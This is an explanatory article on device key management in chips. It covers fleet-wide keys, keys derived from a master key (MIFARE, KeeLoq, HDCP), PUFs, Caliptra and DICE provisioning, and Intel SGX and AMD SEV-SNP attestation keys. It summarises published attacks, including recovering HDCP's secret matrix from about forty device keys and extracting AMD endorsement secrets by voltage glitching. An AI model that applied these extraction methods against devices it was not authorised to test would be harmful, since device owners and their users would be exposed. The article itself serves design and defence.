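| Contents of every chip | Read updates | Forge updates for other chips |
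|---|---|---|
| One symmetric key that decrypts and authenticates | Yes | Yes |
| Two symmetric keys, one for each job | Yes | Yes |
| A symmetric decryption key and a public verification key | Yes | No |
| A symmetric decryption key and no authentication | Yes | Yes |

The Hue lamps fit the first row, and Falcon fits the second because plutooo lists separate keys for signing and encryption. Separate keys help if only the encryption key leaks, for instance from a server that prepares update files. They do not help much against extraction, because both keys are in the same chip and a method that extracts one may also extract the other, as it did for plutooo.

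A symmetric key that decrypts an update can also encrypt a modified one, and the chip will run the modified update if it checks nothing else. This risk, shown in the last row, is easy to overlook because an encrypted update looks protected. The S7-1500's firmware is encrypted, but Red Balloon Security's *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* reports that the controller lacks public-key signature checks on its bootloader and firmware, so an attacker can load modified versions.

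The public verification key in the third row is also the same in every chip, so the maker can still produce identical chips and issue a single update file. An attacker gains nothing by reading this key. Replacing it would be useful to the attacker, but if the key is in ROM, software cannot change it, and physically changing one chip would not affect the others.

Makers of cheap devices have been slow to adopt this design. At the time of Ronen and colleagues' research, few products like smart lamps used public-key checks, and the update software that Atmel and Texas Instruments offered to device makers did not include them. The researchers argue that even an 8-bit processor can verify hash-based signatures, which use only hash functions and avoid the heavy arithmetic of other public-key methods.

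Even with public-key signatures, an attacker can install an old update with a known flaw unless the chip refuses earlier versions, because the old update's signature is still valid. Attackers could do much the same with Falcon.

### Where a shared secret is tolerable

Apple's GID key is the same in every device with a given processor model. It helps keep firmware confidential, so its loss would do limited harm. Someone who extracted it could decrypt the firmware it protects for that processor model, including files saved years earlier, and study the code for flaws.

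Attackers who extracted the GID key could not use it to install modified firmware. As Wong describes, the first code that an Apple device runs is in ROM, and it checks the signature on the next stage against a public key stored there. They also could not impersonate a particular phone or decrypt its files, because Apple protects device-specific secrets with the UID, which the GID does not reveal. Using a new GID for a new processor model also limits how much firmware one leak can expose.

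This holds only if the key has no other use. If Apple derived an attestation key from the GID key and public data such as a serial number, extracting the GID key from one phone would let an attacker sign as any phone with that processor. The Siemens key was harmful partly because the configurations it protected contained individual passwords and keys. NVIDIA's platform keys for Tegra pose a similar risk, since someone with the right key and a copy of the encrypted fuse data could read any individual secrets in it.

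Sharing a key can be unsafe even if the key only keeps data confidential. If every phone encrypted its user's files with the same key, an attacker who extracted it from one phone could read the files on any other phone they got hold of. A shared secret is tolerable when it protects only information that is the same on every device, belongs to the maker, and can become public without making any device accept a false statement or unauthorized code.

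### How to recognise a fleet-wide key

Makers rarely label a key as fleet-wide, but it leaves signs that a reviewer can look for:

- Every device accepts the same encrypted file. Ronen and colleagues found the Hue key this way, and a reviewer can do the same by comparing the updates for two devices. The comparison has to include the headers, because a maker may attach a small individual part to a large common file. If the file has a symmetric tag and no public-key signature, the key can also forge updates.
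- Devices work with each other, or with the maker's software, before anyone has enrolled them. Finck (2023), in *A Decade After Stuxnet*, asks why he could connect to nearly every S7 without credentials. In July 2019 he guessed that there must be a single master key, and six weeks later he had a program that could connect to most S7-1500s.
- The documentation assigns a key to a platform, model, family or firmware version. An earlier study of the S7, which Bitan (2022), in *Soft7*, summarises, found one key for all controllers with the same model and firmware version. That was three years or more of warning for anyone who took the finding as a reason to look for other shared keys.
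- The key is in ROM or in the circuit itself, or the factory programs the same fuse values into every unit.
- A replacement device can decrypt data from the old one, although nobody has transferred a key.
- The maker has no way to reject one device's key without rejecting all the others.

Chips that show none of these signs may still share a secret. In ZigBee Light Link, each lamp joins the network under a different encryption key, and the Switch can derive a key unique to the console, but each derivation uses a shared value. A reviewer who finds a different key in every chip should check which values the key was derived from and which of those an attacker could get elsewhere.

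## Per-device keys derived from a master key

If a maker replaces a fleet-wide key with per-device keys derived from a master key, opening one chip normally exposes only that chip. Anyone who has the master key can still compute every chip's key from its public identifier, so the design's safety depends on where the maker keeps the master key.

### Two published formulas

The formula K_i = KDF(M, label, ID_i) doesn't specify how to arrange the inputs. In the counter mode of Chen's standard, the KDF builds the key from blocks:

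block(n) = PRF(M, n ‖ label ‖ 0x00 ‖ context ‖ L)

The symbol ‖ joins two strings, n is the block's number, L is the key's length in bits, and PRF is the pseudorandom function. The device's identifier goes into the context.

A smartcard version comes from the chip company NXP, which makes the MIFARE family of contactless cards for public transport and door locks. For a 128-bit key, NXP's *Symmetric key diversifications* (2019) gives a shorter formula:

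K_i = AES-CMAC(M, 0x01 ‖ data_i ‖ padding)

Here data_i is 1 to 31 bytes long and contains the card's unique identifier (UID). It can also contain an application number, so that a bus ticket and a library pass on the same card get different keys. One AES-CMAC output is long enough for the whole key, so this version needs no block counter.

The factory computes each card's key once and writes it into the card. NXP's *System level security measures for MIFARE installations* (2020) describes how the reader at a ticket gate later reads the card's UID, computes the card's key from the UID and the master key, and uses that key to secure the rest of the communication. The reader doesn't need a list of card keys, which would be impractical in all but the smallest systems.

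The inputs used to derive a key must be encoded unambiguously. If a designer just joins the digits, card 12 in application 3 and card 1 in application 23 both give 123, and so get the same key. Chen prevents this by requiring an encoding that gives every combination of inputs a different string.

NXP derives card keys with AES-CMAC, although Chen recommends other functions unless the platform has only AES or gains something from using it. With AES-CMAC, someone who knows the master key and can choose enough of the input may be able to force the output to a chosen value, which matters when several parties negotiate a key together. In a card system, anyone who knows the master key can already compute all the card keys, so NXP's choice adds little risk.

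### Why one card's key does not reveal the others

An attacker who has extracted the keys from 999 of 1,000 cards cannot feasibly predict the last card's key unless the pseudorandom function is broken. A method for predicting it would fail on a truly random function, whose value for a new input is unrelated to its earlier values. The method would therefore distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which nobody without the master key can feasibly do. The attacker cannot feasibly recover the master key either, because it would give them the last card's key.

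This protection does not weaken as the attacker opens more cards, but it requires a master key that is random and long enough, because an attacker with one card's key and UID can test guesses at the master key. A computer that tests a billion keys per second would try every possible 40-bit master key in about 18 minutes, so one opened card would expose the whole fleet. Chen recommends a master key at least as long as the intended security level of the derived keys.

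### Where to keep the master key

A maker can keep the master key in its own HSM, put it in the readers, or put it in the devices themselves. For a fleet of 1,000,000 devices, the number exposed is as follows:

| Location of the master key | Attacker opens one device | Attacker opens one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's HSM only | 1 | 0 |
| HSM and every reader | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| HSM and every device | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 if the reader has it too |

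The first row applies when readers are online and forward each card's answer to a server, which uses the HSM to check it. The maker can also give an offline reader the individual keys it needs. The lock system of an office with 500 cards would then store 500 keys, and extracting them would expose those 500 cards.

Many readers, such as those on buses, must work offline, so operators put the master key in the readers. NXP recommends keeping it in a secure application module (SAM), a chip that computes with the key but does not release it. The operator can limit how many operations a SAM performs before it must contact the central system, and can require it to authenticate to that system after every loss of power. With these limits, a thief who takes a reader cannot use its SAM for long and must extract the key to do more.

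NXP considers this less likely than an attack on a card, because an attacker can buy as many cards as they like but has to steal every SAM. That is a fair argument for station gates, but it doesn't apply when the reader is a consumer product. Atmel's *Unique Keys for ATSHA204*, for example, describes an authentication chip whose individual key is derived from its serial number and a root key, and a second chip of the same type that holds the root key and does the checking. Microchip's *Diversified Keys* proposes a similar arrangement for disposable products, with the parent key in the host or the provisioning system. If the host holds the master key and is also sold to consumers, an attacker can simply buy one.

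In the last row, the master key is simply a fleet-wide key.

A maker can reduce the exposure from an extracted master key by using several master keys. NXP's example is a transport system with ticket gates on unattended platforms and top-up machines in supervised buildings. Each card has one key for reducing its balance and another for increasing it, derived from different master keys, and the gates contain only the first master key. Someone who extracts that key from a gate can reduce the balance of any card in the city but not increase it, and that ability has little resale value.

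### Recovering from a stolen master key

If an attacker extracts one card's key, the operator can put that card's UID on a blocklist. This works because the key is useless with any other UID. The blocklist stops working once an attacker has the master key, because a device that imitates cards can then choose a new UID and compute its key whenever the operator blocks the old one.

NXP suggests a separate key, held only by the readers, as a second defence. The reader uses it to compute an authentication tag over the card's UID and balance, and stores the tag on the card. An attacker with the first master key can then restore a card to an earlier balance, but cannot invent a balance or introduce a new card. The tag does not help if the reader that the attacker opened held both keys.

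The operator can also replace the keys on the cards. Readers first receive a new master key alongside the old one. When a passenger presents a card at one of a few selected readers, the reader writes a new key to it, using an update key derived from a separate master key. Other readers accept both old and new keys for a while, then stop accepting the old ones. Imitation cards that still rely on the stolen master key then stop working. Genuine cards that weren't used in the meantime also stop working until their owners update them. Without a way to replace keys, a system can't recover like this, and NXP compares its position after such a theft to that of a system with one key in all its cards.

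### KeeLoq remote controls

KeeLoq is a cipher used in remote controls for cars and garage doors. Each remote has its own key, which the receiver computes from the remote's serial number and a master key called the manufacturer key. Every receiver that the manufacturer sells contains a copy of this master key.

In *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (2008), Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues attacked both ends of the system by measuring power consumption. Ten measurements of a remote were enough to recover its key in a few minutes and make a working copy. This exposed only that remote, as intended when each device has its own key.

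They then used similar techniques to recover the manufacturer key from a receiver. With that key, they could copy other remotes of the same make without touching them, after recording at most two radio transmissions from each. Each transmission includes the remote's unencrypted serial number, which is the only other input needed to derive its key.

In the cost model, the receiver attack is part of F, and c falls to the effort of standing near someone who is opening a garage. Eisenbarth and colleagues point out that a specialist can extract the manufacturer key once, and people with no laboratory skills can then use it. A stronger cipher alone would not have prevented this if receivers still contained the manufacturer key and leaked it through their power consumption.

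### HDCP and its secret matrix

A KeeLoq remote only has to authenticate itself to a receiver, whereas HDCP has to let any video player and any screen agree on a key offline, without either containing the master key. HDCP's designers also wanted it to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates, which is apparently why they designed their own scheme instead of using conventional public-key cryptography. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001) that this scheme exposes the master key.

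A central authority issues each device a public vector of 40 bits, exactly 20 of which are ones, and a private vector of 40 numbers, each 56 bits long. When two devices connect, they exchange public vectors. Each device adds the numbers in its own private vector at the positions where the other's public vector has a one, and keeps the last 56 bits of the sum. Both get the same result, which becomes their shared secret.

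The totals match because the authority computes every private vector from one secret matrix:

private vector = S × public vector

S is a 40-by-40 matrix. It serves as the master key, the public vector as the device's identifier, and the multiplication as the KDF. Crosby and colleagues did not know how the authority generated its keys, but they proved that any method that makes the totals match must be equivalent to using such a matrix.

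Multiplication by a matrix is linear, which a pseudorandom function must not be. If one device's public vector is the sum of two others, its private vector is the sum of their private vectors. A version with two rows and columns, and ordinary whole numbers, shows the consequence:

```
Secret matrix S     3  5
                    5  2

Device A    public (1, 2)    private (3×1 + 5×2, 5×1 + 2×2) = (13, 9)
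Device B    public (2, 1)    private (3×2 + 5×1, 5×2 + 2×1) = (11, 12)

A computes  13×2 +  9×1 = 35
B computes  11×1 + 12×2 = 35
```

An attacker who has extracted both private vectors doesn't know S, so call its top row (a, b) and its bottom row (c, d). The two devices give four equations:

```
a + 2b = 13        c + 2d =  9
2a + b = 11        2c + d = 12
```

The left pair gives a = 3 and b = 5, and the right pair gives c = 5 and d = 2, so the attacker now has the whole matrix. The attacker can then compute that a third device with the public vector (1, 1) has the private vector (8, 7), without having seen the device.

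Device A alone would not have been enough, because many values of a and b satisfy a + 2b = 13. A second device with the public vector (2, 4) would have added no information, because its private vector, (26, 18), is twice A's.

### Forty devices expose all the others

The real matrix contains 1,600 unknown numbers. Each extracted device gives 40 equations, so 40 devices are enough if none of their public vectors is redundant in the way that (2, 4) was. Crosby and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of each size and found that 40 devices were sufficient 29.5% of the time, 44 were sufficient 94% of the time, and 50 almost always were. Devices reveal their public vectors to anyone who connects, so an attacker can check whether a set is sufficient before opening any of the devices. Solving the equations then takes a few seconds on a desktop computer.

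The formula for independent keys, k chips exposed after k extractions, therefore describes HDCP reasonably well up to about the fortieth extraction, after which every HDCP device is exposed. At the invented prices used earlier, $1m to develop an attack and $50,000 per chip, reaching that point would cost the attacker about $3m.

The real price was probably far lower. Some HDCP keys were in video software on ordinary computers, where an attacker could look for them without opening a chip. A company could also buy keys under the licence agreement, which offered 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each. That batch contained many times more keys than anyone needed to reconstruct the matrix. Crosby and colleagues wrote that the authority was selling "a large portion of its master secret" to each licensee.

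The idea behind HDCP was older, and its weakness was already known. Rolf Blom had described a very similar scheme in the early 1980s and tried to maximise the number of colluding users needed to break it for a given amount of storage. A larger matrix raises that number, but every device then has to store a longer private vector. HDCP's 40 numbers take up 280 bytes. To withstand 10,000 extractions, each device would have to store more than 10,000 numbers, or about 70 kilobytes, which conflicts with the goal of saving gates that led to the scheme's choice.

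HDCP players were supposed to reject any screen whose public vector was on a revocation list. An attacker with the matrix could generate new key pairs that were not on the list. They could also build a screen that sent each player's own public vector back to it and computed the matching private vector. The protocol did not require players to check whether the other device had the same public vector as their own, and no list could block such a screen without also blocking genuine players.

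In an earlier note, Crosby suggested repairs to HDCP, such as revoking whole groups of related vectors or replacing the computation with a nonlinear one. Another was to issue no more than 39 different public vectors. This would have kept the complete matrix secret, but all manufacturers would have had to share 39 keys, so a very large batch of devices would have used each key.

### Publication of the HDCP master key

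The warning had little effect. About five years after the paper, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* noted that Hollywood's plans still relied on HDCP, apparently unchanged.

In September 2010, someone posted the complete matrix on a public website, with instructions for computing device keys from it. *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real* (Mastis, 2010) reports that Intel, which had developed HDCP, tested the numbers and found that they worked. Intel believed that someone had calculated the key and that no insider had leaked it. This agrees with the later account of the people who claim responsibility. According to 38C3's *The master key* (2024), the summary of a talk at a hacker conference, they derived the key from public sources and some fairly cheap hardware. The summary does not name the devices or explain how many keys came from each source.

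Nobody could change HDCP's key matrix without making existing players and screens incompatible with new ones. According to TechSpot, Intel said that several hundred licensees would go on using HDCP, and that it could take legal action under American copyright law against anyone who sold a device that exploited the key. Intel also thought that copying discs this way would require special hardware and was unlikely to be worth the cost. It may have been right that the leak would do little commercial damage, but the leak completely broke HDCP's cryptographic protection. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* quotes Intel's confirmation that the leaked code could authenticate a device.

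### What public-key signatures change

If each KeeLoq remote signed its messages with a private key and sent a certificate from the manufacturer, receivers would no longer need a secret master key. Extracting the contents of any number of receivers would then not help an attacker copy a remote.

Signatures can also do the job of HDCP's matrix. Two devices that have never met can exchange certificates, each sign a random number chosen by the other, and check the results offline. In 2001, this took more circuitry than HDCP's design allowed. Crosby and colleagues found a design for RSA, a common public-key method, that took 18,000 gates. They estimated that a complete secure system would fit in under 30,000 gates, three times HDCP's limit.

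Adding certificates does not fix a flawed key derivation. Crosby and colleagues considered a version of HDCP in which the authority signs every public vector, which would have stopped attackers from inventing new devices. But anyone with the matrix could still have computed the private vector behind each signed public vector, and used it to eavesdrop on the device or copy it. The benefit of per-device keys depends on each device having a private key that no one can compute from other devices' keys.

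A maker can still derive each device's private key from a master key M by using KDF(M, ID_i) as the seed for generating the key pair. The master key never has to leave the HSM, even if verifiers are offline, but a thief who gets it can compute every device's private key. If the chips instead generate their own keys, the most valuable secret the maker holds is the issuer's signing key. A thief who gets that key still cannot decrypt data protected by a real chip's key or use the chip's key to sign.

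### Theft or compulsion at the maker

Diversification is useful even to a maker that could use public-key cryptography. The factory needs one HSM and each chip's serial number instead of a protected database of a million secrets. Chen notes that a party that derived a key can derive it again when required. The maker can therefore recompute a broken device's storage key to recover the customer's data, or recreate a verifier's lost records, which it could not do with random keys that the factory had failed to record.

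A master key is worth stealing because anyone who has it can derive the keys of chips the maker sold years ago as well as those it will sell next year. A 128-bit master key is only 16 bytes long, short enough to copy by hand. A thief who copies it doesn't have to attack each chip separately, and the maker may never find out because the original is still in place. NXP names bribery as one way criminals might obtain a master key, though it calls the chance very low in most systems. At least one intelligence agency has already targeted a store of device keys, in the SIM card theft that Anderson describes.

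Instead of stealing keys, a government could order the maker to compute the key of one device. The maker could do this without access to the device and without leaving a trace on it. A maker with no master key and no copies of the device keys cannot comply with such an order. Some makers deliberately keep the ability to compute device keys, as Intel does with the provisioning keys of its processors.

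A maker can limit the loss by using a new, independent master key for each year's production. After ten years of equal production, the theft of one master key would expose a tenth of the fleet. But if the maker derives all ten master keys from one higher key, which Chen's standard allows, the theft of that key would expose the whole fleet.

The maker can also destroy the master key after the last chip leaves the factory, if no verifier needs it. The chips' keys then behave like independent random keys, and the maker can no longer recover them. Customers have to trust that the maker deleted the master key, because no test on a chip can show that every copy is gone.

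## Keys generated on each die

If each chip makes its own key, no outside copy is needed, so the maker has none to delete. The chip can generate a random key once and store it in fuses, or it can derive the same key from its own physical irregularities each time it starts.

### A random number burned into fuses

Caliptra is an open-source security block that chip makers can build into larger processors. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. The industry group CHIPS Alliance publishes the specification, which reached version 2.0 in July 2025. A Caliptra chip can get its root secret in four steps:

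1. While the chip is in its manufacturing state, a test station at the factory requests a secret through the debug port.
2. Code in the chip's ROM confirms the state and reads 512 bits from the chip's own random number generator.
3. The ROM code passes these bits to the fuse controller and signals that it has finished.
4. The station starts the process that burns the bits into the fuses.

The fuses contain the secret in scrambled form, and the hardware unscrambles it with an obfuscation key that is part of the chip design. At each cold start, the hardware derives the chip's identity key from the secret and then erases the working copy. The ROM code can sign with the identity key but cannot read it.

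This method depends on a good random number generator. Suppose a faulty one produces only 32 unpredictable bits and fills in the rest by a fixed rule. In a fleet of 1,000,000 chips, about 116 pairs would have the same secret. An attacker who knew the rule could also expose the whole fleet without extracting a secret from any chip, by computing the public key for each of the 4.3 billion possible secrets and comparing the results with the chips' public keys.

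CHIPS Alliance also lets vendors generate the secret outside the chip, for instance in an HSM, and load it into the fuses, as they did with Caliptra 1.0. A buyer who knows that a chip uses Caliptra therefore still has to ask where its secret was generated.

### A key rebuilt from manufacturing variation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) generates the key from the chip's physical properties instead of storing it. In a PUF made of memory cells, a slight imbalance between a cell's transistors determines whether it settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Most cells settle the same way every time, but nearly balanced ones sometimes change, especially when the temperature varies or as the chip ages. If each cell has a 5% chance of differing from its first reading, a 256-bit key read straight from the cells would be correct only about twice in a million starts (0.95^256).

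The chip therefore stores some extra information, called helper data, which it uses to correct the errors. Suppose it needs a three-bit key and uses five cells for each bit. When the factory sets up the chip, the chip generates a random key, here 101, and repeats each bit five times. It combines the result with the cells by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

```
Cells, first reading     01101   11010   00111
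Key 101, repeated        11111   00000   11111
Helper data (XOR)        10010   11010   11000
```

The chip stores the helper data and erases the key. At a later start, three of the cells settle differently. The chip combines the new reading with the helper data and takes the majority in each group:

```
Cells, new reading       00101   01000   00111
Helper data              10010   11010   11000
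XOR                      10111   10010   11111
Majority                   1       0       1
```

With five cells for each key bit, the bit comes out right unless at least three of its cells change, which happens 0.12% of the time. At that rate, a 256-bit key would still fail at about one start in four, which is too often. With 15 cells for each bit, or 3,840 in all, it would fail about once in 21,000 starts. Real designs use more efficient codes than simple repetition.

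The helper data can be stored in ordinary memory because it does not reveal the key, as long as the cells are equally likely to settle at 0 or 1. The first group's helper data, 10010, could come from cells 01101 with a key bit of 1 or cells 10010 with a key bit of 0. If both are equally likely, an attacker who reads the helper data learns nothing about the key bit.

But suppose that 70% of cells settle at 1. The reading 01101 has more ones, so a key bit of 1 is the better guess, with a 70% chance of being right. The same reasoning on all three groups gives 101, which is the correct key. A guess made this way has a 34% chance of being right, compared with 12.5% for a blind guess. This is one way Anderson's worry about PUFs could come true, because every chip would still work. Designers allow for some bias by using extra cells and hashing the result down to a shorter key.

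A PUF makes some extractions harder, because someone who images the fuses of a switched-off chip finds no key there. But while the chip is running, the key has to be in its circuits, where an attacker can look for it as Krachenfels and colleagues did. A PUF also doesn't guarantee that the factory never had the key. A test station that can read the cells at power-on can combine their values with the helper data to derive the key, as the chip does, so the chip must block outside access to those cells.

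### Enrolment

A verifier has no reason to trust a new key until the issuer certifies it. The chip derives a key pair from its root secret and puts the public half in a certificate request, which it signs with the private half. The test station collects the request and sends it to the issuer's HSM, which signs a certificate. In Caliptra, the resulting identity is called the IDevID, short for initial device identity. Its certificate is valid until the end of the year 9999, and the chip cannot replace the key, so an error at this stage lasts for the life of the chip unless the issuer revokes the certificate.

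The signature on the request proves that the sender has the private key, but not that the key is in a chip. A laptop can generate a key pair and produce an equally valid request. The issuer has to rely on the factory to send only requests from genuine dies.

### What a dishonest test station could do

The simplest fraud is to submit a public key generated elsewhere. CHIPS Alliance warns that an adversary in the supply chain could impersonate a Caliptra 1.0 chip this way. If the operator swaps the key of a chip that goes on to a customer, the chip's signatures will not match its certificate, and the first customer to check will notice. The operator would be less likely to be caught using a die that failed its tests. They could report the die as good, request a certificate in its name for the key generated elsewhere, and throw the die away. The number of certificates would still match the number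 of dies reported as good, so someone would have to count the finished chips to find the discrepancy.

The operator then has an attestation key for a chip that doesn't exist, without having to extract one. No real chip's secret has leaked, so a count of exposed chips would be zero. With each such certificate, the operator can make false statements in the name of one invented chip, and could collect many certificates at a station that processes thousands of dies a week.

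A station that loads secrets from outside can do more damage. It can keep a list of every secret it handles, which exposes every chip it has programmed. It can also load the same secret into several chips, so that a key meant for one chip becomes a batch key. CHIPS Alliance asks vendors to consider both possibilities, including whether a station could load the same secret into different classes of device. A customer can detect duplicates by comparing public keys, but can't tell from the chips whether the station kept a list.

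Generating keys on the die removes the easiest opportunity to copy secrets at the station, but the station still needs close supervision. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the device secret is loaded in a manufacturing state with debug access open. A vendor has to make sure nobody can use that access to read or replace the secret before the fuses lock.

Caliptra 2.0 protects the integrity of certificate requests with a dedicated HMAC key, which CHIPS Alliance lists among the hardware changes. HMAC uses a symmetric key to compute an authentication tag, so the issuer can reject a request without a valid tag. This stops the laptop fraud as long as the operator doesn't have the HMAC key. If every chip contains the same key, an operator who extracts it from one die can again request certificates for chips that don't exist.

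### Layered keys

A chip that signed attestations directly with its root secret would have to give firmware access to that secret, and a flaw in the firmware could then expose it permanently. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a design from the Trusted Computing Group, avoids this by giving each layer of firmware its own secret. The root is the unique device secret (UDS), and the layers receive compound device identifiers (CDIs), terms that Google's *Open Profile for DICE* also uses:

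CDI_1 = KDF(UDS, hash of firmware 1)

CDI_2 = KDF(CDI_1, hash of firmware 2)

When the chip starts, the ROM code hashes the first layer of firmware, computes CDI_1, and locks the UDS until the next restart. The first layer then hashes the second, computes CDI_2, and passes on CDI_2 but not CDI_1. Each layer derives a key pair from its CDI and uses it to sign a certificate for the next layer.

If a flaw in firmware 2 leaks CDI_2, the maker can recover by releasing a fixed version. The new version has a different hash and therefore a different CDI_2, which the attacker cannot compute without CDI_1. Verifiers must also reject the old version, because the attacker can still sign as the old firmware. New firmware cannot fix a leak of the UDS, because anyone who has the UDS can compute the CDIs for any firmware, past or future.

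Caliptra follows this scheme but adds a layer between the device's identity and its firmware:

```
UDS                                           → IDevID     certified by the vendor
  + field entropy                             → LDevID     certified by IDevID
    + hash of first firmware, security state  → AliasFMC   certified by LDevID
      + hash of runtime firmware              → AliasRT    certified by AliasFMC
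```

The keys depend on the chip's security state, which includes whether debugging is unlocked, so a chip has different keys with debugging enabled than in normal use. In version 2.0, each certificate has both a conventional signature and one designed to withstand quantum computers.

### Entropy that the owner adds

Field entropy is a random value that the owner can have the chip burn into its fuses after delivery. It protects against someone who copied the UDS at the factory or in transit. That person can compute the chip's IDevID but not its new LDevID (local device identity), because the chip derives the LDevID from both the UDS and the field entropy.

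Anyone with a stolen UDS can use IDevID to certify a false LDevID, so a valid certificate is not enough to show that a new LDevID belongs to the chip in the rack. CHIPS Alliance expects owners to register the new LDevID through a process that a remote attacker cannot intercept. After that, owners should reject any other LDevID certified by IDevID. The certificates have no revocation service, so the owner should keep a list of accepted identities or revoke a certificate higher in the chain.

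Owners can use this protection only a few times. CHIPS Alliance's ROM documentation for version 2.1 gives the fuse space for field entropy as 256 bits. The main 2.0 specification divides the same space into four 8-byte slots in one passage and two 16-byte slots in another. A buyer who wants to renew the identity after each change of owner should ask the vendor which layout is right. Owners can also leave the slots blank, but then LDevID is no more secure than IDevID.

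Field entropy does little against someone who extracts secrets from the chip after installation. It sits in the same kind of fuses as the UDS, so an attacker who can read one can probably read the other. It protects the owner, but it doesn't help an outside verifier who suspects the data-centre operator, because the operator was responsible for adding the random value. CHIPS Alliance treats attacks that open the chip's package as out of scope, although it recommends shielded fuses against them.

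### Who else has the secret

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which run protected programs inside ordinary processors, depend on two root keys in each processor's fuses. Intel keeps a copy of the root provisioning key, which it uses to recognise genuine processors that request attestation credentials. The root sealing key protects data that programs store on the same machine, so nobody outside the processor needs it. According to Intel, the factory generates this key at random, burns it into the fuses, and removes all traces of it from Intel's systems.

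That last step implies that the sealing key was in Intel's systems for a time. A thief who had compromised Intel's production line could have copied sealing keys before they were deleted. Apple avoids this risk because the chip generates its own UID, which Apple's production line never handles.

The table compares what a thief could get from the maker's systems, without touching any chip.

| Secret | Where it originates | What a thief could get from the maker |
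|---|---|---|
| Intel root provisioning key | Intel's factory systems | The key of every processor on record |
| Intel root sealing key | Intel's factory systems | Nothing after deletion, if it was complete |
| Apple UID | Inside the chip | Nothing |
| Caliptra UDS, generated on the die | Inside the chip | Nothing |
| Caliptra UDS, loaded from outside | The vendor's HSM or another source | Every secret of which the vendor kept a copy |

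Intel needs a copy of the provisioning key because it identifies each processor by a symmetric secret. A maker that enrols public keys does not need copies of the private keys, and keeping them for repairs or out of habit adds a risk that attestation does not require.

### AMD's versioned key

In the first versions of SEV, the AMD technology behind SEV-SNP, each processor signed its attestations with a key that never changed. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that an attacker could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and then sign attestations that claimed any firmware version. Firmware updates could not prevent this because the key stayed the same.

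AMD replaced it with SEV-SNP's attestation key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked out the derivation from firmware they had extracted. It uses a chain of hashes, starting from a root seed in the chip's fuses:

```
root seed = S255 → S254 → ... → S12 → S11 → S10 → S9 → ... → S0
```

Each arrow is one application of the hash function SHA-384. The boot ROM hashes the seed 245 times for firmware version 10 and 244 times for version 11. Version 10 can keep hashing to get the values for version 9 and below, but to get the value for version 11 it would have to reverse SHA-384, which isn't feasible. AMD lets firmware derive the values for older versions so that a machine can still attest under an older version after an update.

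The processor repeats this process for each versioned component. On Milan, AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors and the first with SEV-SNP, these are the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode. Between components, the processor prepends eight zero bytes to the current value and hashes it again, so that no value in one chain also appears in the next. Finally, it runs the result through the KDF from Chen's standard to make the signing key.

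Buhren and colleagues note that someone with the secrets for an old bootloader can combine them with any version numbers for the components that come after it. They do not consider this a flaw, because a compromised bootloader controls those components anyway. But a verifier must then set a minimum version for every component, since a recent microcode version number can't be trusted if the bootloader is out of date.

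The consequences of a leak depend on where along the chain it occurs:

| What leaks from one chip | Keys the attacker can compute | Effect of a firmware update |
|---|---|---|
| The finished VCEK for one version | That one | Verifiers can reject the old version |
| The chain values given to bootloader 10 | Those for bootloader versions up to 10 | Verifiers can require version 11 |
| The root seed | Those for all versions, including future ones | None |

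DICE also gives new firmware new keys, but it uses a hash of the firmware instead of a version number that the firmware's author assigns. AMD's approach lets several releases share one version number and allows the downgrades described above. But if an attacker can make the chip run malicious firmware labelled with a high version number, that firmware gets the keys for that version.

### Where AMD's seed comes from

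AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes how customers obtain certificates but does not state whether the chip or the factory generates the seed. Asad and colleagues say only that AMD fuses secrets into each processor during manufacturing. Shen and Qin found no public documentation of the mechanisms that protect the seed.

The way AMD issues certificates suggests that it keeps a copy of each chip's secret. AMD creates each certificate on request and does not store it. Customers can also request certificates for unreleased firmware to prepare for an update. (The same document seems to contradict this, because its list of errors includes one for version numbers above the latest.) To certify the public key for a version that a chip has never run, AMD must be able to compute that key itself.

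AMD is much more likely to keep each chip's seed, or an equivalent secret, than to have computed all the public keys at the factory and stored only those. The permitted version numbers for a Milan chip give about 537 million combinations, so the public keys would take up some 26 gigabytes per chip even in compressed form. If so, a thief who stole AMD's records could sign as any of the chips in them. That AMD keeps such secrets is an inference from how the service works, and AMD has not confirmed it.

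According to Asad and colleagues, AMD does hold the seeds for an alternative key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). Cloud providers use it when they don't want attestations to identify individual chips. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an interface that providers use to request certificates and "hash sticks", AMD's name for these chains.

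### Extraction with physical access

Buhren and colleagues extracted the endorsement secrets of three generations of EPYC processors by briefly disturbing the supply voltage, using cheap and easily available equipment. The first success took less than six hours on each processor. After some tuning, the average wait for a success was between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes. They made the boot ROM accept their own firmware labelled with the highest possible version, 255, and could then compute a Milan chip's VCEK for every version.

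Buhren and colleagues point out that the secrets of any SEV-capable processor would work for the attack, so an attacker would not need access to the victim's server. The attacker could buy a processor, extract its key in private, and use the key to deceive customers whose virtual machines ran elsewhere. The researchers concluded that SEV's remote attestation was broken on all three generations.

Extracting a chip-unique secret that protects data exposes the data on only one device. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used the same voltage technique on AMD processors that store a computer's disk-encryption key under such a secret. With two to three hours of physical access to a laptop, an attacker could recover its disk key if the disk had no other protection. With Microsoft's BitLocker, a user who had also set a PIN kept whatever protection the PIN offered on its own. To read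 the data on more laptops, an attacker would need physical access to each one.

### The EPYC Milan extraction of 2026

In May 2026, Shen and Qin showed that an attacker could extract a Milan processor's root seed using only software, removing the need for physical access. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the firmware in its flash memory. A data-centre operator has both, and can use the server's remote management controller instead of opening the case.

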